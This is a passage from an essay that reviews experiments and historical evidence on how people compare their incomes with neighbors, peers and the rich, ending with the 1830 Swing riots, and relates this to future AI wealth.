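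By then, searching was no longer anonymous. From 2014, Norwegians could find out who had looked them up, and the number of searches fell 91%, from 16.7 million in the year to October 2014, more than three for every Norwegian, to 1.5 million in the year to October 2016. The drop suggests that many users had been looking up people they knew. Newspapers print the incomes of the richest people and best-paid celebrities every October, so people have little need to search for them. Few would mind a shipping magnate learning that they had looked him up, but they might mind a great deal if a sister-in-law found out. The searches that Reck and colleagues studied were therefore probably less local than the ones that had stopped.

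Perez-Truglia's surveys end in 2013, so they can't show whether the happiness gap narrowed again once the snooping stopped. He told the American Economic Association that governments should not treat transparency as a "lever that is either on or off," because they can disclose incomes in many ways.

The lists do not seem to have damaged the tax system's legitimacy. Hans Christian Holte, the head of the tax administration, credited them for Norwegians' very high trust in his agency, though he is not a neutral source. People complained instead about snooping, including apps that showed the wealth of each household on a street as the user drove past. In response, the government ended anonymous searches but kept the lists.

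### Colleagues' pay in California

Norway's change affected everybody at once, so Perez-Truglia had no randomly chosen control group. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) created one in California for *Inequality at Work*. The Sacramento Bee, a newspaper, had published a searchable database of state employees' pay in March 2008, and the researchers emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses to tell them that the site existed. A few days later they surveyed everyone on those campuses about their pay, jobs and plans. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19% to almost 50%.

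The email upset people who earned less than the median for their unit, meaning the faculty or the other staff of one department. They scored about a tenth of a standard deviation lower than similar people who had not received it, on an index of satisfaction with pay, satisfaction with the job and perceived fairness of pay. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. People above the median did not become any happier. These figures are averages over everyone who received the email, but it led only about 28% of them to the site, so the effect on those who looked could be up to 3.6 times as large.

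Most of the harm fell on the lowest-paid quarter of each unit. Card and colleagues also tested whether people reacted to the size of the shortfall or to their rank, and rank was the better predictor when both were in the same model. If that holds more widely, AI fortunes that grow at the very top would cause little extra resentment, because a worker's rank falls when a colleague overtakes them by $1,000 but not when a colleague who already earned more starts to earn ten times more. Yitzhaki's measure of deprivation, which counts every additional dollar earned by those above a person, would then greatly overstate the resentment.

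Of the UCLA employees who visited the site because of the email, 87% looked up colleagues in their own department and 54% looked up people elsewhere on campus. Only about a quarter looked up colleagues at other campuses or the university's high-profile employees.

Card and colleagues worried that the words "pay inequality" in the email might themselves upset low-paid staff, so they sent some UCLA employees a nearly identical message about a different site, which listed only the pay of the university's top administrators. Among the 503 respondents who received this message, it had little or no effect on low earners' satisfaction or job plans. The researchers meant this as a check on their method, but it also tests Cowen's claim, because the message drew attention to the best-paid people in the organization. The test is weak, since the group is small and most staff presumably already knew that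 chancellors are well paid.

Who counted as "near" depended on the job. When the researchers measured staff against the median for the whole campus rather than just their own department, the effect on low earners shrank. Among faculty, the campus-wide comparison had a fairly large effect, with professors below the campus median becoming less satisfied and those above it more satisfied. This is roughly what Hume would have predicted, since professors in different departments do much the same kind of work, whereas an accounts clerk and a hospital employee on the same campus do not.

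Card and colleagues found that learning of coworkers' higher pay made low-paid workers less satisfied, the opposite of what the tunnel effect predicts. They concede that a worker might be dissatisfied with his pay and newly hopeful about his prospects at the same time, which would also explain the interest in other jobs.

Some dissatisfied employees may have left as a result. By August 2011, employees in the lowest-paid quarter who had received the email were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left the university, against an average of 31%, but the estimate is imprecise. A severe recession had made it hard to find other work, and news of the website had also spread to people who never got the email. The survey included no questions about politics, but looking for another job is a nonpolitical response to local envy.

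### Peers and bosses at a bank

Both studies compare people with near-equals or with a mixture of everyone. *How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2018) is the most direct test of near against distant comparison. It studied 2,060 employees of a large commercial bank in Southeast Asia that discloses little about pay and whose employees rarely discuss it.

Cullen and Perez-Truglia asked each employee to guess the average salary of their peers (people in the same position) and of people in a particular managerial position, and paid more for better guesses. They then chose at random who would see the true average for five managers, and did the same for peers. Employees had guessed their peers' pay fairly well but underestimated managers' pay by 14% on average. The random choice let the researchers compare employees who had started with the same wrong guess, only some of whom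 then learned that others earned more. They tracked hours in the office for the next 90 days through the door-entry system, emails through the servers, and sales for employees in sales roles.

| Effect of believing that others earn 10% more | When the others are peers | When the others are managers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the office | −9.4% | +1.5% |
| Emails sent | −4.3% | +1.3% |
| Sales | −7.3% | +1.1% (not significant) |

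The contrast is sharper in money terms, because most employees' managers earned between two and seven times as much as they did, so 10% of a manager's salary is far more than 10% of a peer's. Employees worked less in response to a small sum going to their peers, but slightly more in response to a much larger sum going to their managers. The separate estimates for hours are only just significant, with p-values of 0.045 for peers and 0.042 for managers, and the true effects could be a good deal smaller. There is stronger evidence that employees reacted differently to peers' and managers' pay, especially for emails and sales.

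Learning that peers earned more also made employees less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and less tolerant of pay inequality in general, while learning that managers earned more had none of these effects. The effect on tolerance of inequality matters for politics because it is a rare case of information about near-equals, but not superiors, changing a broader attitude.

The researchers also varied how far above the employee the manager stood. They asked some junior analysts about the pay of senior analysts, a few promotions away, and others about the pay of the chief economist. When employees learned that managers a few promotions away earned more than they had thought, they expected higher salaries for themselves in five years and worked harder. Learning the same about a position they could not hope to reach had an effect close to zero. Curiosity does not explain why information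 about peers' pay and managers' pay had different effects, since employees valued the two about equally. About a quarter would have given up more than $652, over a week's pay for most of them, to learn what managers earned.

These results look like the tunnel effect inside one company. Cullen and Perez-Truglia warn that the pattern may not carry over to jobs without a career ladder, such as driving for Lyft. The study also offers little evidence about the anger Hirschman described, which comes from people who expected their turn and then stopped expecting it. The analysts who weren't bothered by the chief economist's pay had probably never expected to replace him. A bank that stopped promoting junior analysts because software did the senior analysts' work would disappoint many people who had expected to move up. The bank in the study promoted people often, so it was a poor place to find such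 people.

### Occupation, town and nation in Finland

Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, compared small reference groups with a whole country. In the summer of 2021 they invited 20,000 Finns aged 35 to 45 to take a survey, and about 6,600 responded. Each person first guessed what share of various groups had a lower disposable income than they did. Most then learned their true rank, from official records, in one randomly chosen group: people born in the same year, people with the same level of education, people in the same occupation, people in the same municipality, or all adult Finns. A control group was not told its rank.

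Nine in ten Finns underestimated their income rank in the country, by 22 percentage points on average. For the four narrower groups, every 10 points by which people's actual rank exceeded their guess raised their satisfaction with their income by about 0.07 to 0.10 standard deviations, and learning that they ranked lower than they had guessed reduced it at a similar rate. For the national ranking, the size of the gap between guess and actual rank had no effect on satisfaction. When Xu and colleagues let a separate group choose which ranking to see, 45% chose the one for their occupation and fewer than 6% chose the national one.

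This is strong evidence that people weigh comparisons with similar people more heavily, but it does not quite show that they ignore national ones. On average, learning their national rank made people think their income was fairer, by about as much as learning their rank by age or education did. Almost all of those who learned their national rank had received good news about it. Among people who gave to charity, learning that they ranked higher nationally than they had thought also increased giving. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of national rank on income satisfaction differed clearly from the effects of rank by age and education, but not from the effect of rank by occupation.

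The experiment also would not detect any resentment of a distant elite's growing fortunes, a limitation that matters for AI. A person's rank shows how many people are ahead of them, but not by how much. If ten founders of AI companies each gained another $50 billion, no Finn's rank would change.

The effects were mostly confined to money. Learning their rank had little effect on people's overall life satisfaction and didn't change their support for redistribution. Some people who learned they ranked lower in their occupation than they had believed went on to earn more later in 2021, perhaps because they asked for a raise, but that effect had faded by 2022.

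### Whether online feeds widen the comparison

All these experiments gave people figures they would not otherwise have looked for, but social media shows people the lives of strangers whether or not they ask. Thompson thinks this has made the rich part of everyone's comparison set. The psychologist Séamus Power similarly argues in LSE's *The limits of inequality* (2026) that feeds full of idealized lives spread a sense of relative deprivation even among people who are well off by any historical standard. Yet his own example is a local comparison, in which someone near the bottom of the richest 1% feels poor because the people in their "local world" have more.

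Power's research began with Ireland, where people hardly protested during the financial crash after 2007 but turned out in large numbers against new water charges once the economy was recovering. He thinks people felt the recovery was shared unfairly. That fits the tunnel effect reasonably well, but people may also have been protesting because they had a new bill, and the episode provides little evidence about phones.

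Researchers have good experimental evidence that social media affects mood. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues studied people who gave up Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and by 0.04 among those who left Instagram, compared with people who left for only one week. These effects are small. The Instagram gain came mainly from women under 25, which suggests that worries about looks may matter more there than envy of the rich. But the experiment didn't separate these two causes from each other or from the effect of political news, which was plentiful that autumn.

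An earlier study, *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, suggests that local comparison matters. It used Facebook's staggered rollout to American colleges, which began in 2004. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their campus, and the researchers attributed much of this to unfavorable comparisons with fellow students. Facebook in those years mostly showed students other students, so it made a local reference group more visible, as the Norwegian apps did when they displayed the wealth of a user's Facebook contacts.

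The causal evidence on wealth is thinner. In an online experiment, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *They shouldn’t be richer than me*, showed some participants images of wealth and others natural scenery. Those who saw wealth reported more relative deprivation. In a separate questionnaire, people who saw more displays of wealth on social media also felt more deprived, and their tendency to compare themselves with the better-off partly accounted for the link. But scenery is soothing and contains no people to compare oneself with. Pictures of strangers enjoying themselves inexpensively would have been a fairer comparison, and might have produced some of the same feeling. The experiment also measured only reactions to pictures on a screen, and didn't test whether people who see many rich strangers stop caring what their colleagues earn.

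People seem to keep comparing themselves with people similar to them even when they can look up anyone's income. Norwegians mostly searched for people like themselves in 2014 and 2015, when Facebook was already widely used, and in 2021 few Finns wanted to know where their income ranked nationally. The best support for Thompson is the young Norwegians on low incomes who looked up celebrities. They may be an early sign of how people who grew up online will compare themselves.

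Feeds could still matter even if people kept comparing themselves mostly with their neighbors. Take the household from the earlier example, which earns $60,000 among neighbors who earn the same, and keep γ at 0.5. Suppose that its reference income is a weighted geometric average in which strangers earning $1 million a year now have 5% of the weight. The reference income rises by 15%, to about $69,000, and the household feels as if it had taken a pay cut of 6.8%, or $4,100. If people instead respond to rank, as Card and colleagues found, the same strangers lower the household's position by at most five percentage points. At the rate Xu and colleagues measured in Finland, its satisfaction with its income would fall by only 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations, and the loss would be no larger if the strangers were billionaires.

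## Experiments on visible wealth and support for taxing the rich

Feeling poorer than others matters politically only if it changes what people want from government, and most of the evidence so far does not show that it does. Finns who learned their true rank did not change their support for redistribution, and low-paid staff in California thought about changing jobs. A few researchers have measured whether seeing wealth or poverty, or learning one's own rank, makes people more willing to tax the rich.

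### A poor man in Boston

Sands (2017), in *Exposure to inequality affects support for redistribution*, ran an experiment on the sidewalks of Brookline, Back Bay and Beacon Hill, wealthy and mostly white areas in and around Boston. In the autumn of 2015, student petitioners approached every third adult who walked by. Some asked for a signature supporting a "millionaire's tax," an extra 4% tax on annual income above $1 million that campaigners in Massachusetts were seeking at the time. Others asked for support for reducing the use of plastic bags. Shortly before reaching the petitioner, each person passed an actor who stood nearby without begging or speaking. The actor wore either shabby clothes or clothes suited to meeting a friend for a nice meal. The same men, some white and some black, played both roles, and the conditions rotated every half hour.

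The plastic-bag petition served as a placebo. Some people hurry past a petitioner because a stranger makes them uneasy, whatever the petition is about, and the placebo measures that reaction. The effect of visible poverty on support for the tax is therefore

(tax signatures near the poor man − tax signatures near the well-dressed man) − (the same difference for plastic bags).

In Sands's experiment, petitioners made 2,591 requests for signatures near an actor who was either well-dressed or dressed to look poor. Near the well-dressed actor, 11.4% of people signed a petition to tax the rich, compared with 7.0% near the poor-looking one. For a petition about plastic bags, the rates were 18.0% near the well-dressed actor and 21.6% near the poor-looking one. The poor-looking actor's presence therefore lowered signing of the tax petition by 8 percentage points relative to the plastic-bag petition.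 Sands had predicted the opposite effect before the experiment began.

Her estimates imply these signing rates for each kind of actor:

| Actor nearby | Signed for the tax | Signed on plastic bags |
|---|---|---|
| White, well-dressed | 14.2% | 20.5% |
| White, poor | 6.0% | 23.2% |
| Black, well-dressed | 9.1% | 16.5% |
| Black, poor | 7.9% | 20.5% |

Sands concludes that the poor white man caused the fall in support for the tax, mainly among white men walking past him. But the prosperous-looking white man may instead have made people more willing to tax millionaires. Support was 14% beside him and between 6% and 9% in the other three conditions, and the experiment had no condition without an actor for comparison. Only about 120 people signed the tax petition, and nearly half of the 8-point effect comes from extra plastic-bag signatures, a rise that chance could explain.

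### A BMW in Soweto

Sands and Daniel de Kadt then tried the reverse, showing wealth to people who had little, and published the results in Nature in 2020. They worked in seven neighborhoods of Soweto, the mostly black township in Johannesburg, where the average household income was 32,000 rand a year. That was half the average for black South Africans, according to Reynolds (2020), in *Visible reminders of inequality can raise support for taxing the wealthy*. Petitioners asked people to support higher taxes on the wealthy or, as a placebo, an energy policy. At randomly chosen times, the researchers had a BMW 3 Series parked nearby.

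UC Merced's *Political Scientists Study Effects of Affluence in Newest Nature Publication* (2020) reports that people were 11 percentage points more likely to sign the tax petition when the car was there, after accounting for the placebo. But the car also made people less likely to sign any petition, an effect Reynolds gives as 9%. If that means a drop of 9 percentage points for the energy petition, the same subtraction as in Boston implies that tax signatures rose by only about two points, because 2 − (−9) = 11. Most of the 11-point difference would then come from the drop in energy signatures. The full difference still counts as support for the tax if the car would otherwise have discouraged signers of both petitions equally.

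Sands and de Kadt also analyzed a 2015 survey of Soweto residents. Those with more inequality within a kilometer of their homes were more likely to favor taxing the wealthy, but inequality measured over five or ten kilometers showed no such association. In the American happiness surveys, signs of envy were also clearest over very short distances.

### Why the two experiments point in opposite directions

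The two experiments differed in both the people studied and what they saw. A comfortable Bostonian who passes a man in rags feels richer, while a Soweto resident who passes a BMW feels poorer. Both results follow if people support taxing the rich less when they feel richer. Sands suggests that after seeing the poor man, passersby stopped thinking of themselves as people who would gain from the tax and started thinking they might have to pay it. Several refused to sign, saying they were millionaires or expected to be.

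Sands considered two explanations other than social comparison. Well-off people may defend an unequal system as just when reminded of its inequality, but then the poor black man should have had the same effect as the poor white man. Or white men may believe they know what it takes for a white man to succeed, and so blame a poor white man for his failure, but be less sure what it takes for a black man. Sands could not tell whether blame or comparison explained her results, because both predict stronger reactions to people who resemble oneself. She also had too few black passersby to test whether they reacted most to the poor black man.

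No one has repeated the BMW experiment in a wealthy neighborhood such as Beacon Hill, so luxury cars might raise support for taxing the rich among everyone, including the rich. Race also complicates the comparison, because Soweto is a product of apartheid and a BMW there may represent white wealth as much as wealth in general.

The Soweto result matters most for understanding whom people resent, because it casts doubt on Cowen's view that local envy is politically harmless. Seeing a BMW 3 Series on the street made people more willing to sign a petition to tax the wealthy as a class, even though the car is a mid-sized sedan whose owner could easily have been a local shopkeeper. People seem able to direct a feeling that begins on their own street at a distant group, which would worry the founders of AI companies. But signing a petition takes little effort, and Colin Tredoux and John Dixon,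 whose commentary Reynolds cites, class it as a socially acceptable way of registering dissent. The researchers did not test whether the feeling lasted or led to anything bolder, so the result may not carry over to a vote like California's on taxing billionaires.

Sands also cautioned, in Harvard's account, *Exposure to inequality reduces support for 'millionaire's tax'* (2017), that the Boston result was an in-the-moment reaction and that repeated exposure might reverse it. Most research on where people live fits that guess. It finds that well-off people who live among poorer people tend to favor redistribution more, although scholars disagree about the evidence.

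### Danes and the incomes of people like them

If feelings about rank drive support for taxing the rich, telling people their true rank should change their politics. Denmark is a good place to test this because the state holds everyone's income records. For *Social Positions and Fairness Views on Inequality* (2021), Kristoffer Hvidberg, Claus Kreiner and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed Danes aged 45 to 50 in early 2019. They sent about 50,000 invitations through the online mailbox that Danish authorities use to write to citizens. The main sample had 9,415 people, according to their 2020 slides, *Social Position and Fairness Views*.

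Each person guessed their income rank among Danes born in the same year, and then among those who also shared their sex, municipality, level of education or industry. They also guessed their rank among coworkers, neighbors on the same road or stairwell, and people their age who had attended the same school at 15. The researchers compared the guesses with tax records.

People judged income gaps most unfair among those with the same education or in the same industry. On a scale from 1 (completely fair) to 7 (completely unfair), these gaps scored about 2.5, compared with 2.0 for the whole age group, 2.1 for the municipality and 2.2 for people of the same sex. Hvidberg and colleagues suggest that people expect education and type of work to determine pay, so a large gap seems unjustified when two people are alike in both. All these scores are close to the "fair" end, though, and Denmark is one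 of the most equal countries in the world.

The industry group is labeled "co-workers" but includes everyone of the same age in an industry such as construction or finance. The fairness results don't cover people at the same workplace or on the same street, so they support Hume's idea of nearness more than Cowen's.

Danes also knew least about the income gaps they minded most, those among people with the same education or in the same industry. They guessed the typical income in every group fairly accurately but underestimated what the top 5% earned in these two. People at the 20th percentile of their industry believed on average that they were above the 40th, while those at the 20th percentile of their municipality put themselves around the 30th. People also ranked themselves more accurately among neighbors than among coworkers. If AI multiplies the pay of some software engineers and not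 others, those left behind may take years to learn how large the gap is, and may be angrier about it than about income gaps in their town.

A randomly chosen half of the sample learned their true ranks before the fairness questions. Those who had overestimated their rank thought inequality less fair as a result, by 0.15 standard deviations for their whole age group and by 0.06 to 0.10 for the narrower groups. Those who had underestimated it did not change their views, perhaps because people react more strongly to bad news than to good news. The effects are modest but not trivial, given that a difference of ten places in rank across the whole survey went with about 0.12 standard deviations in perceived fairness, roughly a third of the gap between left-wing and right-wing voters.

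None of this changed how people planned to vote. Learning their rank also had no detectable effect on whether they thought income depended on effort or luck, or on their other attitudes. Party choice was linked to people's longer-term history, including their income rank 15 and 20 years earlier and their father's rank when they were teenagers. In a summary, *How social position shapes views of fairness* (2021), the three economists call political views "stickier" than views of fairness. An AI boom could therefore damage the industry's legitimacy well before it changes election results.

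Real changes in income produced a similar pattern. Danes who had been unemployed for at least three months in one of the previous six years had fallen 12 places in rank on average, compared with similar people who had not. They rated inequality about 0.2 standard deviations more unfair, but their party choice did not differ significantly. Promotion moved people up 8.5 places and made inequality seem fairer to them, especially inequality within their industry. It was also associated with more right-wing voting.

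Hvidberg and colleagues attribute these shifts mainly to rank, but their data on hospital patients suggest that rank isn't the only cause. An unexpected hospital visit lowered people's rank by less than two places, yet made inequality seem more unfair by 0.09 standard deviations. Per place lost, that is about three times the effect of unemployment. People who have had bad luck may be quicker to see luck in other people's incomes. A worker who loses a job to AI would suffer a material loss, a fall in rank and bad luck at once, and the effects of the three can't be separated in the Danish data.

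### Misjudging one's place in the country and in the world

The same method gave a different result in Argentina. *Biased Perceptions of Income Distribution and Preferences for Redistribution* (Cruces, Pérez Truglia and Tetaz, 2012) used a survey of 1,100 households in Greater Buenos Aires, conducted in March 2009. Interviewers told each person that Argentina had 10 million households and asked how many had a lower income than theirs. About 15% of people placed themselves in the correct tenth of the income distribution, 55% placed themselves too low and 30% too high. On average, the poorest fifth placed themselves between the fourth and fifth tenths from the bottom, and the richest fifth between the sixth and seventh.

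Cruces and colleagues think people judge the country by the people around them, so a poor person who lives among poor people thinks he is about average, as does a rich person who lives among the rich. The data support this. After accounting for a household's rank within its own part of the metropolitan area, its actual national rank did not help predict where its members thought they stood nationally. People who said they had friends from all social classes relied less on their local rank.

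This makes it harder to separate local from aggregate comparison. An Argentine who says he is doing well by national standards may only be comparing himself with his neighbors. By the same reasoning, people who live near AI wealth should underestimate their national rank, and people far from it should hardly notice that their rank has fallen.

Interviewers then told a randomly chosen group how many households were actually poorer than theirs, and asked whether the government should help the poor with money, food or jobs. Among people who learned that they were poorer than they had thought, the average share of these three kinds of help they favored rose by 7 percentage points after adjusting for characteristics such as education and age. Without the adjustment it rose by only 3 points, which could be chance. Random assignment should make the adjustment matter little, so the difference suggests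 that the groups were too small to balance out. The effect was larger, and clear with or without the adjustment, among people whose guess had been off by more than one tenth. As in Denmark, people who learned that they were richer than they had thought did not change their views.

A 7-point shift is large compared with the 11-point gap between the poorest and richest fifths. But the questions were about helping the poor, at a time when Argentine politicians were debating cash payments to poor families. Respondents could have wanted help for their own families without wanting to tax anyone in particular.

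Other experiments had different results. Hvidberg and colleagues describe a ten-country study by Hoy and Mager in which people who learned that they ranked lower than they had thought wanted less redistribution. They also describe a Swedish study in which only people who learned that they ranked higher changed their minds, and they wanted less. The Swedish result matches the one for affluent Bostonians, and the Argentine result matches the one from Soweto. These studies give no reliable rule for how a lower rank affects a person's politics.

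The main evidence on gaps between countries comes from *Your Place in the World* (2022), by Dietmar Fehr, Johanna Mollerstrom and Ricardo Perez-Truglia, which reports a two-year survey experiment with a representative sample of Germans. Respondents systematically underestimated their place in the world's income distribution. Learning their true place did not change their support for policies aimed at global inequality.

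The German result may reflect the fact that most participants received good news about their rank, which changed nobody's views in Buenos Aires or Denmark either. It therefore doesn't show that people don't care about global comparisons. The Argentines who changed their minds would also have gained from the policies they supported, whereas Germans who supported global redistribution would probably have paid for it. Because of AI, people in many countries could eventually get the opposite news, that they are falling behind the United States or China. The reactions of Germans who learn they are richer than most Indians don't show how people would respond to that news.

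### Does living amid inequality weaken belief in meritocracy?

Experiments last minutes, so they don't measure the effects of living near wealth for years. The best-known attempt to measure the long-run political effect in America is *False Consciousness or Class Awareness?* by Newman, Johnston and Lown (2015). They studied how local inequality affects belief in meritocracy, the idea that hard work gets people ahead. They argued that in more unequal places, poorer people become more likely to reject meritocracy and richer people more likely to accept it. If they are right, places where AI has made some residents rich should become politically divided by income, even if everyone there started with the same beliefs.

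Frederick Solt and colleagues disputed this in two papers. In *Economic inequality and belief in meritocracy in the United States* (2016), they showed that the results Newman and colleagues had reported did not support the conclusion, and that even those results depended on pooling three different measures of meritocracy, which is reasonable only if all three capture the same belief. In *Economic inequality and class consciousness* (2017), they tested a related claim from the original article, that poor people surrounded by inequality come to see America as divided into haves and have-nots and to count themselves among the have-nots. They found that this held, at best, in the one survey Newman and colleagues had used, and they found no sign of it in other surveys.

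The critics have the better case. The original claim is also hard to establish with any survey, because it is about the difference between an effect on the poor and an effect on the rich, and estimating that difference takes far more data than estimating an average effect. People also choose where to live. A poor person who believes in getting ahead may move to an expensive, unequal city for that reason, which would hide any disillusionment the city later caused. The failure of this claim does not weaken the Boston and Soweto experiments, but it removes the main American evidence that their short-lived effects build up into lasting class politics.

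### Choosing who sees the rich

A 2025 experiment, published in PNAS Nexus, came closer to controlling what people see over time. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and the London School of Economics built a computer model of people who observe their contacts' wealth and vote on taxes. They then tested its predictions online with 1,440 Americans, who voted on tax rates in a group game, according to Nautilus. The researchers varied who could see whose wealth, so that some poor participants saw mostly other poor people and others saw many rich ones.

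Support for redistribution was lowest in networks that kept rich and poor apart. According to LSE's *Seeing the rich makes people favour redistribution but also increases political division*, poor participants in those networks often felt fairly satisfied because they could not see the far higher scores of the wealthy. When poor participants could see many rich ones, groups voted for more taxation and ended up more equal, but also more dissatisfied and divided. *Whom you observe in your daily life alters your willingness to tax the rich* (Petrova, 2025) likewise reports that visible wealth raises support for redistribution but also increases polarization and personal discontent.

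This is the best experimental support for Thompson's worry about Instagram. The poor participants envied only the people they could see, as Cowen would expect, and changing who was visible was enough to change the vote. It also suggests that the calm Runciman found in Britain could be fragile. But outside the game, people who see the rich don't immediately get to vote on their taxes. Parties and campaigners have to offer that choice, and the Danish results suggest that party loyalties change slowly.

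These experiments also leave out where the money came from. The Soweto petitioners did not explain how the BMW's owner had paid for it, and neither they nor the game's designers presented AI as the source of the gap. The source could matter a good deal, because people who ranked higher in the Danish survey were more inclined to credit effort for income differences, while those who ranked lower were more inclined to credit luck. Someone who joined an AI company a year before its value soared can credit his wealth to either, and his old classmates will probably credit it to luck.

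## Threshing machines and the English riots of 1830

In 1830, English farm laborers could see one source of their employers' gains, the threshing machine in a barn where they used to work. Starting that summer, they smashed hundreds of these machines, burned barns and haystacks, and sent farmers and landlords threatening letters signed "Captain Swing," an invented avenger. The Swing riots included about 3,000 incidents. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) quotes two economists who call them by far the largest case of popular unrest in England since 1700.

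### The work the machine took

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Laborers did it by hand through the winter, beating the crop with a flail, a stick swung overhead. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, write that threshing provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. They quote a landowner near Canterbury whose parish had 23 barns and no threshing machines, and who estimated that at least fifteen men could thresh there until May.

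Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought many more after 1810, as prices fell and the machines became more reliable. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold and a water-powered one about tenfold. At the lower rate, three people could do the work of the fifteen men near Canterbury, and farmers could use women and boys instead of men. In 1834, unemployment rose by 7.6 percentage points between summer and winter in parishes with machines and by 5.5 points elsewhere. Caprettini and Voth call these figures winter unemployment rates, but their table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8%, so the figures are probably seasonal increases. Machines made no difference to unemployment in summer.

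Laborers had objected to threshing machines from the start. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes a farmer in Wimbledon who installed one in 1791 and offered to thresh his neighbors' crops with it. Local laborers then muttered about setting fire to the machine.

Most of the rioters of 1830 were landless laborers on daily or weekly wages, and some were village craftsmen. On August 24, a gang of about two dozen made the first recorded attack on a machine that year, in the Kent hamlet of Wingmore. The gang had already warned local farmers to stop using their machines or lose them. Some farmers complied, and the gang went after the rest. A few small farmers joined in. Their grievance was that they could not afford the machines that gave large farms an advantage, and in 1822 one such farmer in East Anglia had bribed men to break a machine.

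As the unrest spread, rioters also threatened landowners, drove out the parish officials who handed out poor relief, and confronted parsons over tithes, the share of farm produce or income owed to the church. Some extorted money and food. Nearly all their targets lived nearby, and the rioters would have known many of them personally.

### Isolating the machines' effect

Caprettini and Voth studied whether the machines caused the riots or were merely found in the same places. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, some for farms that came with a machine and others from makers listing their customers. They added machines listed in official farming surveys, then compared the machines' locations with a historical society's record of the riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a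 recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

This comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect on unrest. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, and poor parishes might have had both more machines and more anger. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the effect. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to sow on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Soil thus affected whether farmers bought machines, but should not have affected unrest in any other way. Parishes with heavy soil had no fewer riots before 1830 than others, and they were similar in population density, poor relief and the share of people working in farming.

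A parish made up entirely of heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If the machines account for the whole difference in riots, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 / 0.034).

The estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine is too large to take literally. Advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertised one. Each recorded machine therefore stands for several unrecorded ones, which inflates the effect per machine. Even so, 6.4 riots for each of about 600 recorded machines makes 3,800 riots, more than took place. The estimate has a wide margin of error, so the true figure may be much lower, or soil may have affected unrest in ways the checks missed. The simpler comparison, which controls for parish characteristics but ignores soil, gives about 0.35 riots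 per recorded machine, or some 200 in all, which is probably too low because of the missing machines. Machines clearly raised the risk of a riot, but the data don't show what share of the riots they caused.

The effect also depended on whether laborers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing center, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth think this is because laborers near the towns could leave for other jobs. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, where laborers had often kept a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons don't use the soil method, and the researchers call them suggestive. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs. That is a reasonable inference from the pattern,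 but he and Caprettini had too little data on poor relief to test it.

### How the riots spread

Parishes that rioted were often next to each other, but that might only be because neighbors shared the same soil and poverty. To separate the effect of nearby riots from these shared conditions, Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, followed 10,335 parishes over 40 weeks. They compared each parish with itself in other weeks and allowed for whatever affected the whole country at the time. The number of nearby riots changed over those weeks, while soil and poverty hardly did.

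Each additional riot within 10 kilometers of a parish added 0.0029 riots there the following week, an increase of more than half over the average of 0.0054 a week. A typical parish had 34 neighbors within that distance, so each riot led to about 0.1 more riots nearby a week later. At the height of the unrest, each riot led to more than one other, and the number of riots grew.

News of the riots seems to have traveled by word of mouth. Parishes near a fair had more riots in the week after it, mainly if there had already been riots near the fairground. Being close to a coach stop or a town with a newspaper made no difference, and most laborers could not read. Riots also spread more easily to parishes that had recently petitioned Parliament about slavery, Catholic rights or parliamentary reform, which suggests that local activists helped organize the riots. *The Interaction of Structural Factors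 and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2022) later found that economic conditions set off the riots and that the spread of riots between places more than tripled the direct effect of those conditions.

The riots spread locally, but this isn't evidence of the kind of local comparison that matters for envy. Laborers were learning that others had rioted, which showed them that rioting was possible and perhaps how to do it, without any comparison of incomes. Arrests reduced further rioting in the parish where they took place but not in surrounding parishes, so laborers apparently weren't weighing their neighbors' punishments either. Griffin gives more weight to lenient sentencing. The first machine-breakers got four days in jail when the maximum was seven years' transportation to a penal colony, and he thinks laborers elsewhere took the sentence as a vindication.

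The concessions that some rioters won may have led other laborers to compare themselves with them. News of concessions seems to have spread at a fair in Norwich on November 27, 1830, and two days later people rioted in several parishes near the city. A laborer who heard that men in the next village had won higher pay would have met all of Runciman's conditions for relative deprivation, including the belief that he could get the same. But he would also have learned that rioting worked. Aidt and colleagues found no systematic records of concessions, so they could not test either possibility.

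### Wages, poor relief and the Luddites

Some historians think the machines get too much attention. Griffin points out that farmers in many places had used threshing machines for decades without collective opposition, so the machines alone can't explain why laborers rose in 1830. The riots followed a poor harvest, and poor relief had become less generous since the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Around Maidstone the protests were mainly about wages. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, cite a royal commission of 1834 that attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the rest to agitators or beer shops. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, so most of the roughly 3,000 incidents must have involved something else.

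The objection is right that the rioters' demands went well beyond machines. It explains the causes less well, because a machine that did the winter's threshing would cause unemployment, lower wages, and push more families onto parish relief. The commission would have counted a man who lost his threshing work as unemployed.

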